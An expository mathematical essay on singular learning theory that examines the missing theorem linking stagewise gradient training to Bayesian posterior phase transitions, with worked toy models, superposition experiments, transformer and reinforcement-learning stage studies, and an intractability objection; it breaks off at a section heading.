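# Why no theorem links a gradient trajectory to a sequence of posterior phases

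## The two learning processes and the missing theorem

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the search for values that fit the data. There are two mathematical descriptions of this search. In the first, an algorithm starts from a single setting of the weights and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error. In the second, which comes from Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution over all possible settings changes as more data arrive. Engineers almost always train networks in the first way.

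Both processes can go in stages. In gradient training, the error often hardly falls for long stretches and then drops suddenly. In Bayesian learning, the posterior distribution can shift abruptly from one region of weights to another as the number of data points grows. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, proves that this can happen in models where many different settings of the weights compute the same function, such as neural networks.

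In some small networks, the stages of gradient training resemble the sequence of posterior phases, but nobody has derived one from the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the bridge between them as an open problem, to be attempted first in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the Bayesian theory to divide training runs into stages, but add that the general connection "remains to be understood". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the two as "conjecturally related". In practice, researchers model the optimizer's path as an idealized Bayesian process, derive predictions from that model, and test them on real networks, as in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). Successful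 predictions support the analogy in the cases tested but don't explain why it should hold.

### A point that moves

The vector w lists the model's d weights. The model assigns each observation x a probability p(x|w), and the loss of w on x is −log p(x|w), which is large when that probability is small. The population loss L(w) is the average loss over the true distribution of the data, and L_n(w) is the average over n samples. For a model that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the loss is half the squared error plus a constant.

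The gradient ∇L(w), the vector of partial derivatives of L, points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent takes small steps the opposite way. In the limit of infinitely small steps it becomes gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method used in practice, computes each step on a small random batch of data, so its path fluctuates around the smooth one.

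By the chain rule, the loss changes along gradient flow at the rate dL/dt = −|∇L(w)|². The loss therefore never rises, and it almost stops falling near critical points, where ∇L = 0. Some critical points are local minima, and others are saddles, from which at least one direction leads downhill. A trajectory that passes close to a saddle lingers there while the loss barely changes, which produces a plateau on the training curve. A training transition occurs when a single run moves from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of the next.

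### A distribution that changes shape

The Bayesian account begins with a prior φ(w), a probability density over the weights chosen in advance of the data. After n independent samples, Bayes' rule multiplies φ(w) by the probability that w gave to those samples. That probability is a product of n factors and equals exp(−nL_n(w)), so the posterior density is

φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw.

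Restricting the same integral to a region W gives Z_n(W), and the free energy of the region is F_n(W) = −log Z_n(W). For two non-overlapping regions A and B, the posterior mass of A divided by that of B is exp(F_n(B) − F_n(A)), so a region whose free energy is lower by 3 has about twenty times as much mass.

A region can have low free energy because its best weights fit well, or because many of its weights fit nearly as well as the best. The sample size n multiplies the loss in the exponent, so fit matters more as data accumulate. Comparing regions exactly also requires a measure of how many weights fit nearly as well as the best.

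### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, supply one for neural networks by adapting a global quantity of Watanabe's. Take a local minimum w* of L, and a small closed ball around it in which the loss never drops below L(w*). Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

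for some constant c > 0, a positive rational number λ and a positive integer m. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and m is its multiplicity.

For the bowl L = w₁² + w₂², the low-loss set is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4. If the tolerance ε becomes sixteen times smaller, the low-loss area shrinks sixteenfold for the bowl but only halves for the second loss. The second minimum is more degenerate, meaning that the weights can move in more ways without much effect on the loss. In Levine's example L = a²b², the zero-loss set is a pair of crossing lines, and the low-loss area is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

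An ordinary quadratic minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and its curvature affects only the constant c. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change λ. A measure of complexity should have this property, since relabelling a network's weights should not make it simpler. Each time a small tolerance is halved, specifying the low-loss set takes about λ more bits. For networks too large for λ to be calculated algebraically, Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near w* with a discrete, small-batch form of Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with added Gaussian noise.

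### Watanabe's free energy formula

The central theorem of the theory turns this volume exponent into a statement about posterior mass. For a region W whose lowest-loss point is w*,

F_n(W) = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the derivation for the whole parameter space, and Lau and colleagues carry it over to a neighbourhood of one local minimum.

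The λ log n term comes from a short calculation if one ignores the prior and the sampling noise in L_n. Take exp(−nL(w*)) out of the integral. What is left is the integral of exp(−n(L(w) − L(w*))), and sorting the weights by their excess loss ε turns it into an integral over ε alone. With m = 1 that is

∫ e^(−nε) dV(ε) ≈ cλ ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−nε) dε = cΓ(λ+1) n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here. Minus the logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n. A multiplicity above 1 adds a factor (log n)^(m−1) to the integral, hence the log log term. The hard part of the theorem is to show that random fluctuations in L_n disturb nothing beyond the bounded remainder. Near a degenerate minimum the usual quadratic approximation is useless, and Watanabe replaces it with a theorem of Hironaka's that rewrites the loss, in suitable coordinates, as a product of powers.

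The theorem has conditions. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, sets out the basic ones:

- The parameter space is compact, and finitely many inequalities between analytic functions (functions equal to their own power series) carve it out.
- The prior is a non-negative analytic function times a positive differentiable one.
- The log ratio between the true density and the model's density is analytic in w and has enough finite moments.
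- The mean of that log ratio is at least a fixed positive multiple of its mean square, for all weights near the optimum. The literature's name for this condition is relatively finite variance.

The version for a region has further conditions. The point w* must minimize L over the region and lie in its interior, the prior must be positive there, and w* must be at least as degenerate as any other minimizer in the region. The variance condition must also hold for the region alone, with w* in place of the truth, and all the region's minimizers must describe the same data distribution.

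Watanabe shows that the relatively finite variance condition holds automatically when the model can represent the truth exactly, or when the optimum is unique with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). When neither is the case, the condition can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently. The region around an early stage of learning must have a best loss above the global minimum, so the model cannot represent the truth inside that region. The first guarantee therefore does not apply to the regions where a theory of stages needs it. If the region's minimum is also degenerate, the condition becomes an extra assumption. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

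### Where two phases cross

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use the formula to compare regions of one network. They cover the parameter space with finitely many regions, each with a minimizer in its interior, and call the regions phases. For a phase α they replace L_n by L and fold everything of order log log n or smaller into a constant c_α:

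F_n(α) ≈ nL(w*_α) + λ_α log n + c_α

Two phases α and β hold equal mass when their free energies agree. Subtract one from the other, write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the value at β minus the value at α, and the result is the crossing equation:

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

Its solution is the critical sample size. Suppose β has the lower loss and the higher LLC (ΔL < 0 and Δλ > 0). Small samples then favour α, because the logarithmic term outweighs the linear one, and large samples favour β. If the constants are equal, the equation reduces to n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. With ΔL = −0.01 and Δλ = 1, the crossing is at n ≈ 647. A constant difference Δc = 1 moves it to about 764, so the constants matter, but less than the ratio Δλ/ΔL. If β has a lower loss, LLC and constant than α, there is no crossing, because α never has the lower free energy.

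The crossing compares only two phases, and a third may hold more posterior mass than either of them at that sample size. The formula is also asymptotic in n, while a crossing happens at a finite n, so the accuracy of the approximation there has to be checked empirically. Chen and colleagues do this by sampling for a toy model of superposition, a small network that represents more features in its hidden layer than the layer has dimensions.

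### A network with two weights

Almost every difficulty in relating the two processes already shows up in a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies them and outputs the product ab. The target is a number s > 0, and the loss, without its constant, is

L(a,b) = ½(s − ab)².

The partial derivatives are −b(s − ab) and −a(s − ab), so the critical points are the origin and the curve ab = s. At the origin the loss is s²/2 and the Hessian has eigenvalues s and −s. The loss rises along a = −b and falls along a = b, so the origin is a saddle.

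Every point of the curve ab = s is a global minimum. The loss is quadratic across the curve, so weights with loss below ε form a strip of width proportional to ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. A theorem in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) covers models of this type, in which the data are a polynomial function of the weights plus Gaussian noise. If the map from weights to outputs has full rank k at every solution, the coefficient is k/2 with multiplicity 1, and here k = 1. The origin has no LLC in the sense defined above, because half of any small disc around it has lower loss than the origin, so the volume V(ε) does not shrink to zero.

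Now start gradient flow at a = b = α, with α small. The equations treat a and b alike, so the two stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation of population growth. Starting from u = α², its solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + ((s − α²)/α²) e^(−2st)),

and u reaches half its final value at

t = (1/2s) ln((s − α²)/α²).

For α = 0.001, the half-way time is 6.9 when s = 1 and 13.1 when s = 0.5. With s = 1, the product takes until t = 5.8 to reach a tenth of its target but only 2.2 more units of time to reach nine tenths, so the loss plateaus and then drops. A network with a single weight and loss ½(s − a)² has no such plateau. Starting from zero, it closes half the gap by t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever s is.

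*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) found these dynamics in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices. With suitable starting weights, the network splits into independent pairs like (a,b), one for each correlation strength s between inputs and outputs, and it learns stronger correlations first. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) attributes the stage-like learning to depth and contrasts it with the simple exponential approach of shallow networks.

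For the Bayesian side of the same example, let each observation be a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean s and variance 1, let the model predict mean ab, and give a and b independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance σ². The data bear on the weights only through the product u. Its prior density is

K₀(|u|/σ²) / (πσ²),

where K₀ is the modified Bessel function of the second kind, which grows like a logarithm as its argument approaches zero and decays roughly exponentially for large arguments. The prior therefore has an infinitely high but thin spike at u = 0. The reason is simple enough: a product is close to zero as soon as either factor is. If ȳ is the mean of the n observations, the posterior density of u is proportional to

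K₀(|u|/σ²) exp(−n(ȳ − u)²/2).

For large n the exponential confines u to a window of width about 1/√n around s. The integral then shrinks like n^(−1/2), and the free energy contains ½ log n, as λ = 1/2 requires. (Gaussian priors on unbounded weights violate the compactness condition, but here one can do the integral directly.)

The spike matters at small n. Suppose σ = 1 and ȳ = s. By numerical integration, more than half of the posterior mass lies below u = s/2 until n is about 3 when s = 1, or about 7 when s = 0.5.

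Putting both cases into one network gives a sequence. Let

L = ½(1 − a₁b₁)² + ½(0.5 − a₂b₂)²

and start all four weights at 0.001. The loss stays near 0.625, drops to 0.125 around t = 6.9, stays there, and drops to zero around t = 13.1. In the posterior, with one noisy observation of each product per sample, most likely neither product has passed half its target until n is about 3. From then until about 7 the likeliest state is that only the first has, and after that both have. The order is the same on both sides.

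The agreement comes from two separate calculations, so it doesn't establish a link. In training, u grows near the saddle at rate 2s, so the pair with larger s escapes sooner. In the Bayesian calculation, n observations contribute a log-likelihood of ns²/2 against u = 0, so the pair with larger s needs fewer observations. The borders at half the target are also chosen by hand. The free energy formula requires a local minimum, and there is none around the saddle.

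### Three strengths of the missing theorem

Watanabe's formula is proved for the posterior and does not include training time. It depends on the sample size n, the loss, λ, m and the prior, but not on the number of steps, the learning rate, the batch size or the starting weights. Increasing n means comparing posteriors on larger data sets, whereas a training run can pass through all its stages on a fixed data set. A theorem connecting the posterior to training has to introduce time, and it could do so at three levels of ambition.

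The set form is the weakest. It would guarantee, for some class of networks and starting points, that every plateau a training run visits is a phase that dominates the posterior at some n, meaning that it holds more mass than any other phase. Even this is demanding, because few phases may qualify. Ignoring constants, the free energy of a phase is nL + λ log n. If each phase is plotted as a point, with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis, the phases that dominate at some n are the corners on the lower-left boundary of the points' convex hull.

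A run could break the rule with three phases whose (λ, L) values are (1, 0.05), (2, 0.04) and (3, 0.01). Each step lowers the loss and raises λ, and each consecutive pair crosses, the first and second phases near n = 647 and the second and third near n = 172. The middle phase never dominates, because the posterior moves directly from the first phase to the third near n = 282. A run that paused at all three would violate the set form, even though each of its transitions has a matching crossing. Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for a chain of transitions, which is that the loss saved per unit of added λ must shrink from each transition to the next.

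The order form adds that the phases come in the same sequence, so a plateau earlier in training dominates at a smaller n. The loss falls along gradient flow and, ignoring constants, also falls from each dominant phase to the next as n grows. So if every plateau visited dominates at some n, the two orders can hardly differ. The order form makes a separate claim when the constants are large enough to matter at small n, or when training is noisy enough for the loss to rise between plateaus.

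Neither form requires training to visit every phase of the posterior. Chen and colleagues state that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. A posterior can shift its mass between regions that are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, but a training run has to travel through the space between them and may never make the same move.

The timing form is the strongest. It requires an increasing function n(t) such that, apart from brief transitions, a run at time t is near the phase that dominates the posterior at sample size n(t). For a single finished run, such a function always exists once the order is right, because one can draw an increasing curve through the matched pairs. In the four-weight example, any increasing curve with n(6.9) = 3 and n(13.1) = 7 works. The timing form therefore adds something beyond the order only if the function is fixed before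 the run, from quantities such as the learning rate, the prior and the initialization scale α, or if one function works for a whole class of runs.

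## The view that posterior transitions stand behind training transitions

In 2023, Chen and colleagues made the most direct proposal for relating the two sequences, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It states that the transitions that occur in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents. Suppose that a training run leaves the neighbourhood of one critical point and settles near another. The Bayesian antecedent of this transition, if it has one, is a shift of posterior mass between the same two phases as the sample grows. Below some sample size, the phase the run left has more mass, and above that size, the phase it reached has more.

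A few months earlier, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) had already conjectured in a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, that most of what researchers call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. They conceded that a training run is like a single particle, and that physics has no notion of a phase transition in a single particle. They still expected a link, on the grounds that the geometry of the loss determines both where a trajectory slows down and how the posterior divides its mass.

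Chen and colleagues make the same argument about critical points, and think it is no coincidence that the same ones appear in both training and the posterior. They are more careful about transitions, stating that there is "no necessary relation" between the two kinds. They hypothesize only that training transitions have posterior transitions behind them, but not the converse.

They also say that a training transition that lowered both the loss and the LLC would count against the hypothesis. Training lowers the loss, so ΔL in the crossing equation is negative, and with equal constants the equation has a solution only if the LLC rises. If the LLC fell instead, the training transition would have no antecedent posterior transition unless the constants differed enough to compensate. The hypothesis is thus mostly the claim that training moves from less complex solutions to more complex ones, as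 measured by the LLC.

### Six features in two dimensions

The test case is the toy model of superposition. It is an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input. The input consists of six numbers, called features, and the network must squeeze them through a hidden layer of two. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix, b is a vector of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That makes 18 parameters. Only one feature is nonzero in any given input: chance picks one of the six and gives it a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The loss is the average squared distance between input and output.

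Each column W_i of W is a vector in the plane that represents feature i. When feature i has the value μ, output j is ReLU(μ W_i·W_j + b_j). Feature i therefore contributes to its own output in proportion to the squared length of W_i, and it leaks into any other output j for which W_j lies within 90 degrees of W_i. A negative bias b_j suppresses the leak but also cuts off small values of feature j.

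Four arrows of length 1 at right angles don't leak, so with zero biases they reproduce four features perfectly. The other two features have arrows of length zero, so the network outputs zero for them. Each adds 1/18 to the loss, because it is active one time in six and the average of μ² is 1/3. Five or six arrows fit in the plane only if neighbours leak into each other, and the best solutions compensate with longer arrows and negative biases.

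Chen and colleagues prove that these regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of the loss. The polygons come in variants. If the bias of an ignored feature is exactly 1/12, the network always outputs that feature's average value, which lowers the loss by 1/144. A plus sign in the label marks each such feature. In a 4-gon, a large negative bias can switch off a corner, so that the network ignores one more feature. A minus sign marks each switched-off corner. Together the variants make up 18 known families of critical points.

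| Critical point | Arrow length | Bias at the corners | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 0.11111 | estimates only |
| 5-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5+-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Each exact LLC in the table is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises at that point. At the 6-gon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss rises in 17 of 18 directions and the LLC is 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow (two numbers) and its bias can also vary slightly without changing the output, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. At the 5+-gon, the sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow exactly zero, so the LLC is again 8.5.

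No such count is available for the 4-gons, where the loss has no well-defined second derivatives because their values depend on the direction of approach. Even in the simpler version with four features, the calculation gives 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 depending on the side of approach. Watanabe's formula assumes an analytic log ratio, so applying it to 4-gons is an extrapolation. This matters because most of the training transitions that Chen and colleagues observed involve 4-gons.

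### The crossing at n ≈ 601

The 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon (ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055) but a higher LLC (Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5), so the posterior should shift from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as the sample grows.

For the constants, Chen and colleagues count only the prior. A standard Gaussian prior gives a point w a density proportional to exp(−½|w|²), so a phase pays a penalty of ½|w*|² in free energy. The penalty is about 3.624 for the 5-gon and 6.378 for the 6-gon, whose arrows and biases are larger. The difference is Δc = 2.7535, and the crossing equation becomes

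−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

with the solution n ≈ 601. Without the constants the crossing would be at about 445. The handover is gradual: by the same formula, the 5-gon has about six times the mass of the 6-gon at n = 500, and the 6-gon about six times the mass of the 5-gon at n = 700.

To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with Markov chains, random walks that visit each region in proportion to its mass if they run long enough. At each sample size they drew ten data sets and ran six chains on each, which gave 3,000 weight settings per data set. They sorted the settings by the number of corners and positive biases, and inspected clusters to make sure they lay near the known critical points. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

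That is close agreement for an asymptotic formula with a rough constant, but the paper leaves a factor of two unclear. The printed probability model is proportional to exp(−½|x − f(x)|²), so its log loss is half the squared error, while the crossing equation uses the full squared error. Halving ΔL would move the predicted crossing to about 1,317, far outside the range where the sampled posterior changes over. Perhaps the sampler also left out the half, in which case the comparison stands.

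Versions with fewer features also behave as the formula implies. With five features, the sampled posterior passes from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the 4+-gon never dominates even though it has lower loss than the 4-gon. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and dominates at every sample size.

The sampling is unreliable when n is too small or too large. Below about n = 400 in the six-feature network, the samples spread so far from the critical points that sorting them becomes unreliable. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the region of the 5+-gon and hardly ever left it, although the 6-gon has a lower loss. The method therefore works for the 5-gon to 6-gon transition, which falls between these limits, but not for transitions at small n.

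### What the training runs did

Chen and colleagues trained the same network with SGD from two kinds of starting point. In one experiment, they started each run at a 4-gon, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the weights, so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early on. They used 1,000 training samples, a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, and trained each run for 4,500 epochs. Seven of the 30 random seeds produced a run with a transition, and three of those seven runs went from the 4+-gon to the 5-gon.

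In the other experiment, they drew 400 starting points from the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 passes on a set of the same size. These runs also spent much of their time on plateaus, at losses that match those of the known critical points.

The table lists the training transitions from the two experiments. The losses of the 4-gon variants follow from the rule above, which adds 1/18 for each feature without a working arrow and subtracts 1/144 for each plus sign.

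| Sequence of plateaus | Features represented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4++−−− → 4+−− → 4− | 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 4+−−− → 4−− | 1 → 2 | 0.271 → 0.222 |
| 4++−− → 4+− → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 |
| 4++− → 4+ → 5 → 5+ | 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 |

Every step except the last adds a feature, and at each of these steps the loss falls while the estimated LLC rises. The estimates are least reliable on the plateaus with the highest loss. There the sampler often moved to a lower loss and returned negative values, which reflects the difficulty of defining an LLC at a saddle.

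Both starting points slightly favor the hypothesis. A run that begins next to a critical point is likely to plateau at one, and a run that begins at a posterior sample starts where the posterior has mass. Neither is the usual random initialization, so the experiments are better evidence of how runs move between k-gons than of how they would reach k-gons from a random start.

### Which of these transitions have antecedents

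For each training transition, Chen and colleagues compared the free energies of the two phases as functions of n. For the step from the 4+-gon to the 5-gon, ΔL is −0.03543, Δλ is about 2 and Δc is 1.62, so the two curves cross near n = 380. They conclude that all the observed transitions probably have antecedents, except possibly two for which the analysis is inconclusive.

The exceptions are 4++−−− → 4+−− and 4+−−− → 4−−, the two steps from one represented feature to two. The estimated LLC rises only from 1.90 to 2.10 in the first and from 1.62 to 1.69 in the second, with standard deviations between 0.76 and 1.00. Taken at face value, these estimates imply crossings near n = 23 and n = 14. A formula for large n is not very reliable at such small values, and a small change in the LLC or the constants could remove either crossing.

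An antecedent only requires two phases to swap places in the ranking by posterior mass, and neither has to be at the top. The 5-gon and the 5+-gon swap near n = 1,600, when the 6-gon already has more mass than either. By the same formula, the 5+-gon never dominates, because it has less mass than the 5-gon before the swap and less than the 6-gon from about n = 200 onwards. Yet training runs do settle at the 5+-gon. The toy model therefore satisfies the antecedent hypothesis at this step but violates the set form of the missing theorem, which requires every plateau to be a phase that dominates at some n.

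The posterior's main transition, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, is also the one with the best evidence in the posterior. Chen and colleagues never saw a training run make this transition, though they allow that it may happen with a low probability per step. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which doesn't require every posterior transition to have a counterpart in training. But no transition has been both sampled cleanly in the six-feature posterior and observed in an SGD run.

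It is not very surprising that nearly all the training transitions have antecedents. Among the k-gons, a lower loss mostly goes with a higher LLC, because representing another feature uses up free directions. Almost any move from one k-gon to another that lowers the loss would therefore pass the test. The evidence shows that this network's landscape has the right shape for antecedents to exist, but it does not show that the posterior influences which transitions occur in training.

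### The slope condition

A harder test is whether the transitions also come in the right order. With equal constants, two phases cross where n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. The left side increases with n for n above 3, so a later crossing means a larger increase in LLC per unit decrease in loss.

In the plot of loss against LLC, lines connecting the phases in the order a training run visits them form a path. Each segment goes down and to the right, with slope ΔL/Δλ. If the posterior goes through the same transitions in the same order as the sample size n grows, each segment must be less steep than the one before it, so the path bends upwards. If a segment were steeper than the one before it, the posterior would make the later training transition at a smaller n than the earlier one.

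The slope is about −0.018 for the step from the 4+-gon to the 5-gon and −0.0046 for the step from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon. The path flattens, as the condition requires, and Chen and colleagues report that all the sequences they observed meet this condition. The path bends least where the run passes through the 4+-gon on its way to the 5-gon, because the two critical sample sizes there are close together.

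The result is less decisive than it looks. Each step from one 4-gon variant to another in the table lowers the loss by the same amount, 7/144 or about 0.0486, so within the 4-gons the slope condition requires only that the LLC rise by more at each step than at the step before. These increases are differences between noisy estimates, and at the high-loss end the noise is several times larger than they are. Only the last segment, from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon, has an exact slope.

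The condition also leaves out phases that are not on the path. It involves comparisons among the 4+-gon, the 5-gon and the 5+-gon but not with the 6-gon, so a path can satisfy it and still end in a phase that never dominates. The condition also omits the constants, which shift the crossing between the 4+-gon and the 5-gon from 327 to 380. A shift of that size can reverse the order of two crossings that lie close together.

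### Stages in transformers

The toy model is small enough for its critical points to be known, but those of larger networks are not, so later studies have looked for rises in the LLC instead. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tracked the estimated LLC through the training of two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and solved linear regression problems from examples in its input.

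They placed the boundaries between stages where the LLC curve levels off or turns, and then checked what the network had learned in each stage. In the language model, most stages match well with what the network learned. It first learns which word fragment tends to follow which, then common longer sequences. After that it forms an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again.

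| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1: pairs of fragments | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| Language 2: longer sequences | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| Language 3: induction circuit, first part | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| Language 4: induction circuit, second part | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| Language 5: no clear change found | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 |
| Regression 1: ignores the examples | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
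| Regression 2: learns from the examples | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| Regression 3: specializes | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| Regression 4: specializes further | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| Regression 5: no clear change found | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

In this study, Hoogland and colleagues assume the link more than they test it. They call the Bayesian learning process an analogy that guided their method, and they don't compare posterior phases with one another. They test whether the LLC usefully signals changes inside a network, and it mostly does.

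Three rows of the table fit the hypothesis poorly, because the loss and the LLC fall together. In the fourth regression stage the LLC drops by 44.1. For a crossing at n = 1,000, the constant term would have to rise by about 305 (44.1 × log 1,000) just to offset that drop. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the fall in the LLC comes from weights in the normalization layers going to zero, which makes the output insensitive to many other parameters. They say that no current theory of how networks develop accounts for such stages.

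A defender can answer that the stages in which the LLC falls are not transitions between phases. Lowering the LLC at nearly constant loss also lowers the free energy, and a network could do this by drifting within one region. That may well be right, but the defender then needs an independent criterion for what counts as a transition. If a fall in the LLC is enough to disqualify a stage, the claim that the LLC rises at transitions cannot be falsified.

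The slope condition would also fail for the language model's stages. The loss saved per unit of added LLC falls from 0.088 in the first stage to 0.054 in the second, but is 0.19 in the fifth. This is only suggestive, because the stage boundaries are turning points of an LLC curve, and nobody has shown that the network is near a critical point of the loss at any of them.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

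*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* comes closer to a test. In reinforcement learning, a network uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The paper replaces the loss with the regret, which is how far the expected reward falls short of the best possible, and proves a version of the free energy formula for the resulting posterior over policies. From this it predicts that sudden drops in regret during training should come with rises in the LLC.

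In the experiment, a simulated mouse looks for cheese in a grid of 11 × 11 open cells. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some training episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. With suitable settings, the network first learns to go up or left at random, then to head for the corner but take the cheese if it is on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the mean estimated LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, which agrees with the prediction.

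This confirms a consequence of the hypothesis. The posterior transitions themselves would be crossings between these phases at definite sample sizes, but the main experiment doesn't sample the posterior over policies or show where it moves from one phase to another. The paper matches SGD training to the posterior only loosely, by treating the trajectories that SGD has seen as the sample.

Its data do suggest a stricter test. When the reward loses little value with delay, some runs skip the middle phase and go directly from the random policy to the optimal one. The posterior can skip a phase too. With the mean LLCs above, zero regret in the final phase and equal constants, the middle phase dominates at some n only if the first phase's regret is more than about 1.48 times the middle phase's. One could calculate both regrets for each setting, re-estimate the LLCs where the setting changes them,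 and check whether training skips the middle phase in the same cases as the posterior.

### Influence functions that peak

The third line of work starts from the link. The influence of one training example on another is how the loss on the second would change if the first had more weight. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses a Bayesian version, which equals minus the covariance of the two losses under the posterior.

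Suppose that the posterior is split between two phases, with a share π in one and 1 − π in the other. The covariance then has two parts: the average covariance inside the phases, and a term from the difference between them,

π(1 − π) × (difference in mean loss on example i) × (difference in mean loss on example j).

The factor π(1 − π) is largest when the mass is split evenly between the two phases and zero when one phase has all of it. Influence between examples should therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for examples on which the two phases disagree, and it may also change sign.

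The paper finds such peaks and sign changes in a deep linear network that learns a hierarchy of animals and plants. An example of a dog helps the network learn about sparrows while the network is separating animals from plants, but hurts once it is separating mammals from birds. Briefly removing an example has the largest effect when the example's influence is at its peak. In the Pythia language models, influence between fragments that belong to repeated patterns starts to change around step 128 and peaks near step 30,000, which fits what others have found about the growth of the induction circuit.

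These results make the Bayesian model useful, but they don't show whether a posterior transition stands behind the training transition. The estimator samples around a single checkpoint, with a penalty that keeps the samples nearby, so they never cover the full posterior divided between two distant phases. For the linear network, the paper also derives how influence changes over time from the strength of the correlations learned so far. This derivation gives the same non-monotonic pattern without using posterior phases. The paper describes the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as its main theoretical gap.

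### The objection from intractability

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic difficulty in a review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* on the forum LessWrong. Singular learning theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, while people can actually run SGD, so the two must differ. The difference can be large. For example, given enough messages and their encrypted versions, a posterior over a cipher's possible keys concentrates on the right one, but a training procedure would have to break the cipher to find that key as reliably.

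Kosoy calls the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD a missing piece, but she does not conclude that the theory is useless. She suggests looking for a version in which a tractable algorithm replaces exact inference. The algorithm might be a sampling method that converges to the posterior in the limit, with some geometric quantity controlling how long this takes.

Proponents answer that the link is an empirical matter. Daniel Murfet, who co-proposed the hypothesis, said in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that no rigorous argument justifies the step from the posterior to SGD, and that researchers have to test the hypothesis's predictions empirically. Murfet thus grants Kosoy's theoretical point, and the case for the link depends on experiments like those above.

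The hypothesis can withstand the objection better than this reply suggests, because it doesn't require SGD to compute a posterior. Once a run has moved between two phases, whether their free energies cross depends on their losses, LLCs and constants, however hard the posterior is to compute. Intractability means that training cannot follow some posterior transitions, which Chen and colleagues allow for.

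The objection is stronger against using the posterior to predict what a run will do next. The toy model gives a small example. With the 1,000 training samples used there, the 6-gon dominates the sampled posterior. Based on the posterior, one would expect a run at the 5-gon to move on to the 6-gon, but Chen and colleagues saw runs move on from it only to the 5+-gon.

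## The view that noisy training samples from a posterior

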